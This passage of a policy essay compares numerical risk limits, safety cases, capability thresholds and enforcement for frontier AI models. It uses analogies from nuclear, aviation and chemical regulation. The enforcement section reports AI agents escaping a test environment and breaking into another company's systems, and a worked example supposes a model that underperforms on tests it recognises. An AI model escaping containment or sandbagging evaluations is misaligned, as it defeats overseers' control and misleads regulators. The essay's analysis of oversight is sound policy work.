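Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that the bill would let officials block a model only if the danger was imminent and nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar". Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the thresholds came directly from California law, and accepted that it might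 be time to reconsider them.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. Both accidents exceed the threshold of 50 people, so the threshold doesn't distinguish between the models. A court would have to decide whether a 1 in 10 million chance is "material". Britain's tolerability limits, by contrast, restrict how often a given harm may happen.

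The figures can also exclude serious dangers. If a model contributed to 100 separate accidents that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else, 4,000 people would die without any one accident reaching the threshold. The draft bill's requirement that a danger be imminent creates another gap. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths would cause 1,000 deaths a year on average, but officials would struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

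Legislators have chosen different words for likelihood, and the choice affects how much a law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's wording, "foreseeable and material" risk, with an earlier version of New York's bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Few catastrophes would meet New York's test, because a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance is not probable in the ordinary sense. California's wording is broader and better suited to rare disasters, but a judge must still decide how likely a harm has to be, which a numerical target would settle in advance.

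### Voluntary promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies' promises include "robust internal controls" and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

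The companies have since agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each should have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because each company's standards are internal, two companies could both pass their audits with very different levels of risk.

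Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation. That may be the quickest way to get auditors into these companies, which has some value when states have barely begun to do this. But the agreement is only a promise, so the government can't fine a company for missing a deadline.

The White House has also developed a way to vet frontier models before release. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the vetting relies on a probability, an argument or a set of tests. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, but hiding the standard a model has to meet is much harder to justify.

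### Capability thresholds

Most company policies and the tiers in the European Code rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards. For example, in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a threshold where a model gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021 did.

This test only requires the company to find out what the model can do. That is usually easier than estimating how likely an attack is, as a numerical risk target would require, or explaining why the model behaves as it does, as a demonstrated-understanding rule would require.

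Thresholds have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for weapons capabilities. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with an agent that could browse the web and run programs. Neither company had proof that its model was dangerous, but waiting for proof would have been worse, so it is useful that a threshold can work even when the evidence is unclear.

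But a capability threshold doesn't limit the risk that remains after a company adds its safeguards. Suppose two companies' models both reach the threshold, and one company's safeguards stop 99 in 100 attackers while the other's stop 90. The second company lets through ten times as many attackers, yet both have followed their policies. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to avoid this by deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Companies have mostly set capability thresholds without first setting risk thresholds.

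OpenAI uses 2021 as a fixed baseline for comparison, but it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its response to a danger may therefore depend on what its least careful competitor does.

### How the company policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion.

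| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies also avoid firm commitments on major decisions, using phrases like "may consider" about pausing development, and several measure their risk against competitors' models. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, which is what supporters of demonstrated understanding most want them to do.

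Stelling and Murray did this work at SaferAI, so their ideal policy unsurprisingly states risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. A company that preferred written arguments would lose marks. But the preference for numbers can't explain all the low scores. The thresholds often lacked measurable conditions of any kind, even ones in words, so the companies did badly by the standards of both approaches.

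Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They gave credit for making a commitment, regardless of how well it would work. Some companies have rewritten their policies since December 2025, so individual scores may be out of date.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, reached a similar verdict in its *AI Safety Index* the same month. Its panel of outside experts graded eight companies on a wider range of practices. No company got better than a C+ overall, or better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Panel member Stuart Russell complained that companies could neither justify nor improve their estimates of the risk of losing control, which are far above the limit he wants. The companies' own policies give little reason to think the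 grades are far wrong on this point, though an institute that wants a pause may choose strict graders.

### Numbers that companies have adopted

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, went further than most companies towards numerical limits. In a policy published in August 2025, it said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons. It also required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

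An advantage of these limits is that an outsider with access to the model and the questions can check them, and xAI can't meet them by redefining "severe". A few thousand test requests are enough to tell a rate of 1 in 20 from 1 in 30.

xAI's numerical limits measure how a model behaves on a particular test, and a regulator would need much more information to estimate the risk of harm from them. If a user rewords a request 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Whether that answer leads to an attack depends on who the user is and what the answer contains. The limit for lying is also very generous, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. The limits seem to reflect what xAI's models could achieve at the time more than a judgement about how much danger the public should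 accept.

Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is also a number that measures something other than the chance of harm. So the companies that have adopted figures have chosen things they can measure. This is a reasonable start, but it is still far from the limits used for nuclear plants or airliners.

### The first year of enforcement

The first serious test of California's law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed their own containment failures around the same time, according to LawAI (2026).

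Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Most of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and a break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside those categories.

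This is a serious flaw in a law meant to gather evidence. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment and does limited damage is like an offshore gas leak that doesn't catch fire. If companies have to report only disasters, the state will get very little information until it is too late to use it. Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents.

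California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has still been able to act. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal documents, which METR has no power to do. It doesn't mean that OpenAI broke SB 53 or any other law. An investigation after the event is also a poor substitute for a duty to report. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill with stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

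It is harder to tell whether the laws have made any model safer. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies had already promised to publish safety policies, so their existence isn't evidence that the laws work. Better evidence would be a company delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard because a regulator questioned its reasoning, as some oil companies did after HSE queried their safety cases. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The first audits required in Illinois are more than a year away, and several generations of models will probably come out before then.

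## Combining numbers with understanding

None of the European or American AI laws requires a company to meet a numerical risk limit or to wait for a regulator to accept its safety case. A government could require both, but it would have to decide which comes first and whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on the other.

### What other industries do

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) compares five fields and finds that each combines fixed requirements with estimates of probability. To test a system against a fixed requirement, engineers choose a few severe accidents, make pessimistic assumptions and check whether the system copes. The system passes or fails, and engineers don't have to estimate how likely the accidents are. To estimate probabilities, analysts consider as many accidents as they can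 and use the most realistic figures available.

| Field | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must survive a broken cooling pipe even if the worst single failure in a safety system happens at the same time | Estimates of core damage across thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An airliner must still climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
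| Finance | A bank must survive an imagined severe recession | The loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 day in 20 |
| Cybersecurity | Scores for how severe a software flaw is, whatever the chance of an attack | Simulations of expected yearly losses |
| Submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Occasional estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

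Fields differ in how much they rely on numbers and how much on understanding. Banks rely mainly on probabilities, with stress tests as a backstop. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certifying a boat, because nobody can verify them.

The survey shows that combining numbers with understanding is normal, but not that it makes an industry safe. The cybersecurity example also fits poorly, because a severity score helps engineers decide which flaw to fix first but doesn't guarantee any level of safety.

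For AI, Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers would model the routes from their systems to real harm and estimate how likely and how bad each would be. Independent experts would audit these risk models. The regulator would then compare the results with a tolerance set in advance by politicians and decide whether to license the release. Touzet and colleagues also want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, though Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, treat the link between the two as unsettled. One simple way to connect them would be to include in the safety case the claim that the added risk is below the limit, with the estimate as evidence. Each uncertain assumption, such as the number of attackers, would be recorded as a doubt that the company has to answer.

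Touzet and colleagues go further for the most severe risks, whose probability they think "must be zero". No industry in their survey achieves that. For example, a reactor that passes the broken-pipe test can still melt down in a flood. Touzet and colleagues also concede that AI developers can't yet offer even ordinary fixed guarantees. Nobody can list all the credible accidents for a general-purpose system, models sometimes find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test for loss of control. They therefore call for urgent research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.

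They also predict in a footnote that risk estimates are likely to get worse just when society needs firm guarantees, because models will have become too capable for the benchmarks or learned to hide what they can do. If so, a regulator can't rely on estimates while waiting for the proofs.

### Who sets the limit and who has to meet it

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, a public body decides how much risk is acceptable, companies must prove that they meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking after the product is on the market. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, can withdraw a plant's licence until the operator has reduced the risk and submitted a new safety case.

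Food regulation is a simple example of combining numbers with understanding. Regulators set maximum levels for pesticide residues, a known danger that a laboratory can measure. In several countries, manufacturers also have to identify the hazards in their own production process and the points at which they can control each one. This requirement is meant to catch dangers particular to the factory.

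Behrens and Özcan call AI an "inversion" of this system because the companies define acceptable risk themselves. They wrote before the European Code of Practice and California's SB 53 existed, but those rules still leave the level of risk largely to the companies. They overstate the role of numbers in nuclear power by describing the American benchmark for core damage as mandatory, but the main point of their comparison still holds. They also blame the 2008 financial crisis partly on American regulators who trusted banks to assess their own risks, which suggests that a sophisticated risk model doesn't help much if nobody outside the company checks it.

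### A limit with a duty to go further

British regulators set an upper limit on risk, and the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") duty requires companies below it to keep reducing risk. A frontier AI company under this rule couldn't stop once its estimated risk met the limit. It would have to list further safeguards and justify any it left out.

The justification may be hard to judge. Suppose a model adds 4 in a million a year to the risk of a biological attack, the limit is 10 in a million, and a better filter would halve the added risk. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, the filter would prevent 0.002 deaths a year on average. At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $20,000 a year, and the company could reasonably decline to add the filter. If an attack would start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the same filter is worth $200 million a year. As long as experts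 disagree about which attack is realistic, the company can choose the estimate it prefers.

British inspectors can rely on established good practice, but an AI regulator would have to publish its own minimum list of safeguards and update it often.

The duty to go further also attracts political opposition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removed a similar duty from its final Part 53 reactor rule, according to the law firm K&L Gates. The draft would have required plants to keep the public's exposure to radioactive discharges as low as reasonably achievable, but the NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient. Without such a duty, a company has little reason to improve once it meets the limit.

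### Risk-informed decisions

The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which are based solely on the calculated risk, from "risk-informed" decisions, which are also based on engineering judgement, safety margins and past performance. The NRC rejects risk-based decisions for reactors, but it still values the calculation, which can show where rules are stricter than necessary or too weak.

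The NRC explains how this works in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide for plants that want to change the terms of their licence. The agency expects a change to satisfy five principles. The second column applies them to an AI company that wants to relax a filter because it blocks too many legitimate biologists.

| Principle for a nuclear plant | Possible equivalent for the filter |
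|---|---|
| The change complies with the regulations | The filter still meets any fixed rules on dangerous requests |
| Several layers of protection remain | Other safeguards would stop an attacker who gets past the filter |
| Safety margins are still sufficient | The model's test scores are well below the danger mark |
| Any increase in risk is small | The estimated added risk rises only slightly |
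| The plant monitors the effects | The company tracks what the filter now lets through and can reverse the change |

The plant has to justify its method of calculating risk, and the NRC holds the calculation to a higher standard the more the decision depends on it. That would be a good rule for AI. A rough estimate could support a small change to a filter, but not the release of a much more capable model.

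The NRC considered whether it could, in theory, let plants drop every protection that wasn't strictly necessary. It chose to allow only small increases in risk, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to frontier AI.

Small increases can still add up over a series of updates, just as marginal risk can over a series of releases. The NRC therefore requires each risk assessment to reflect earlier changes, and an AI regulator would need the same rule.

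Risk-informed regulation could fail in AI for the more basic reason that regulators have very little to weigh alongside a risk calculation. The NRC can treat a calculation as one input because decades of detailed regulations supply the others. An AI regulator that copied the method today would depend heavily on the judgement of individual reviewers, and companies would struggle to predict its decisions.

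### Integrity levels

Engineers use integrity levels when they can't measure a failure rate reliably, as with aircraft software. The higher the level, the more thoroughly they must design, check and test the system. They set the level for aircraft software by how severe a failure would be, and for chemical plants usually by how much protection the plant needs.

Suppose a fuel tank with no automatic shut-off would overflow and catch fire once in 20 years, and the company's target is once in 100,000 years. To meet the target, the shut-off must fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it at the third of four levels. Engineers building it would have to follow stricter procedures than for a device at the lowest level.

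A regulator could assign levels to frontier models according to the worst harm they could plausibly help cause. At the lowest level, the company might only have to run its own tests. At the highest, it might need outside testers, safeguards built by separate teams, strong protection against theft and a full record of how it trained the model. Feakins and colleagues think the capability levels in companies' own policies could play a similar role, although they note that safety engineers have long had doubts about integrity levels.

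The main reservation is that following a demanding process doesn't prove that the result rarely fails. Engineers know from long experience which practices find faults in ordinary software. Nobody knows how much safer most of the corresponding practices make an AI model, so the demands at each level would be partly guesswork. The assigned level could also be wrong from the start, as it was when Boeing classified the 737 MAX's control software.

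Integrity levels have a practical advantage over both a probability and a full explanation. An inspector can check whether the company did the required work, and the company knows before training starts what that work is.

### Mistakes with targets

In chemical plants, whether the integrity level is adequate depends on the risk target used to set it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that similar plants with similar hazards sometimes use targets that differ by orders of magnitude, with no clear reason. In the fuel tank example, a target of once in 1,000 years would allow the shut-off to fail once in 50 demands, which would lower its integrity level from the third to the lowest.

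Stanley and colleagues, who are consultants, found that engineers often confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group. Some make the individual limit ten times stricter because ten people are exposed, although one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others are exposed. Group risk needs its own limit. HSE, for example, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

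Another mistake is to compare the risk of a single accident with a limit meant for the whole site. Stanley and colleagues suggest dividing the limit by ten, assuming that a site has about ten comparable accidents. If an AI company with ten separate misuse scenarios compared each one with the full limit, it could pass every comparison while running ten times the permitted risk.

Stanley and colleagues draw their evidence from their own consulting work, so it doesn't show how common these errors are. They also saw cases in which several errors happened to cancel out. But chemical engineers have worked with these targets for decades, and AI companies would have no such experience. A regulator should therefore publish the target for each scenario rather than leave companies to derive their own. It should also watch for companies forgetting about ALARP once the calculation gives an acceptable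 answer, another habit that Stanley and colleagues describe.

### Independent barriers

Some fixed requirements don't need a numerical target. Nuclear regulators insist on defence in depth, which means safety must never depend entirely on one component, person or procedure. In its 2018 guide, the NRC tells plants to consider whether a change would let a single cause defeat several layers of defence at once. Plants have to reason about this as well as calculate it, because the risk assessment includes only some of the possible shared causes.

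The regulator could require that no single trick gets dangerous help from a frontier model. Testers could check this by switching off one safeguard at a time and attacking the rest. The company wouldn't have to estimate the number of attackers or explain how the model works internally.

The barriers have to be different. If two filters each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and a tenth of those misses come from a weakness they share, together they miss about 1 in 900. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would reduce that only to about 1 in 1,000. The company would do better to add a different kind of barrier, such as checking who its customers are.

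This requirement would effectively ban companies from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. A legislature might want that result, but it should choose it openly. Barriers between the model and its users also don't protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it, so the company would need separate internal barriers, such as limits on what the model can access and staff who can stop it.

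### One release under three rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The regulator worries about a cyberattack that cuts off a large city's electricity for a week, and allows the model to add at most 10 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of such an attack. The company's best estimate of the added risk is 4 in 10,000, and its experts' estimates range from 1 to 50 in 10,000.

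The company has a filter for dangerous requests and a monitor for suspicious accounts. A reviewer finds that both run on copies of the same AI model. The new model also scores lower on hacking tests when it seems to recognise them as tests, and the company can't explain why.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Release, if the rule uses the best estimate | 4 in 10,000 is within the limit, though the top of the range is five times over it |
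| Demonstrated understanding | Refuse for now | The safeguards share a weakness, and nobody can explain the test scores |
| Combination | Limited release, after changes | The company fixes the safeguards and restricts access until it can explain the scores |

The combined rule requires the safeguards to be independent and the experts' highest estimate to be within the limit. It also requires the regulator to restrict access while important results remain unexplained. The company rebuilds the monitor on a different model and offers the product only to security firms it has vetted. The experts' highest estimate falls to 8 in 10,000. The regulator allows sales to those firms for six months.

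The numerical rule could easily have missed the shared weakness, since the experts might not have known about it. Requiring understanding exposed the weakness, but the company might never be able to explain the test scores, and the regulator would then have to refuse indefinitely or lower its standard. The combined rule gave the company something it could do, but the outcome still depends on the experts being right about how much vetting customers reduces the risk.

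The verdicts also differ if the facts are reversed. Suppose the reviewers find no gaps in the company's argument, but the best estimate is 30 in 10,000 because so many criminals would want the model. The numerical rule blocks the release. A regulator that required only understanding might approve it, because the company has described the danger accurately and the safeguards work as described. The combined rule blocks it until the company reduces the risk.

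Combining the two rules is stricter than using either alone only if a company has to satisfy each one separately. If reviewers can trade one against the other, companies will use whichever is stronger, their risk estimate or their argument, to excuse the weaker one. The regulator should therefore decide in advance which requirements a company can't trade away. Independent safeguards are a good candidate because testers can check them.

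The regulator also needs more options than yes and no. Jackson and colleagues describe thresholds as decision points for stopping development, restricting a release or investing more in safeguards. Without such options, the regulator in the example would have had to choose between an unrestricted sale and a ban.

### Who bears the burden of proof

For the most capable models, a company may have neither a credible estimate nor a convincing explanation. In that case, the company can't release the model if it has to show that the model is safe, but it can if the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous. Who bears the burden of proof probably matters more than the choice between numbers and understanding, because it decides the cases in which both have failed.

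SUBSAFE puts the burden of proof entirely on the people who want the submarine to sail. Without verifiable evidence, they have no basis for certification, however well they did the work. Behrens and Özcan found that companies also bore this burden in all four industries they studied. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would do nearly the opposite by requiring officials to show an imminent danger before they could block a model.

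The case for refusing a release is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible. The company collects the profits and knows the most about the model, so it should pay for the evidence. A refusal also gives it a reason to fund research into better estimates and explanations, which it might otherwise leave to others. But a strict regulator could refuse every frontier model, including ones that would have helped doctors or found dangerous software flaws before criminals did. A refusal in one country wouldn't stop releases elsewhere, and Behrens and Özcan point out that an unreleased model can still be stolen.

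Limited release would let the company gather evidence while exposing fewer people to the risk, much as drug companies test a medicine on small groups before selling it widely. Suppose 10,000 vetted customers each hold 100 conversations a day for six months. If none of those 180 million conversations causes a serious failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate for such customers below about 1 in 60 million. That is useful evidence about accidents but provides little information about attackers, whom the vetting was meant to exclude. Limited release makes sense only if the company can withdraw the model and a single failure wouldn't be a catastrophe.

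A temporary permission can easily become permanent, because customers start to depend on the product. The permission should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the company presents new evidence. If the regulator had to prove that something had gone wrong before ending the trial, the burden of proof would shift from the company to the regulator without anyone having decided that it should.

Supporters of allowing the release can reply that most products reach the market without proof of safety, and that courts and regulators deal with the harm afterwards. An unproven danger may not exist, while the benefits of a useful model are often obvious. This is a reasonable way to treat a model whose worst likely failure is modest and reversible, but a poor way to treat one that might help cause a pandemic, because nobody can compensate the victims. It also rewards companies for not looking for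 dangerous abilities. A company that never searches will have no evidence of any, and under this rule it could release its model sooner than a competitor that searched carefully and found something troubling.

The burden of proof could reasonably depend on how severe the harm could be. A regulator might allow a model if people could recover from its worst plausible failure, limit its release if the harm could be serious but the company could still withdraw the model, and refuse it if a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. The regulator would have to sort models into these groups before anyone had good estimates of their failure rates, probably by testing their capabilities. If the tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the regulator should assume the model has it, because otherwise companies will have a reason to run inconclusive tests.
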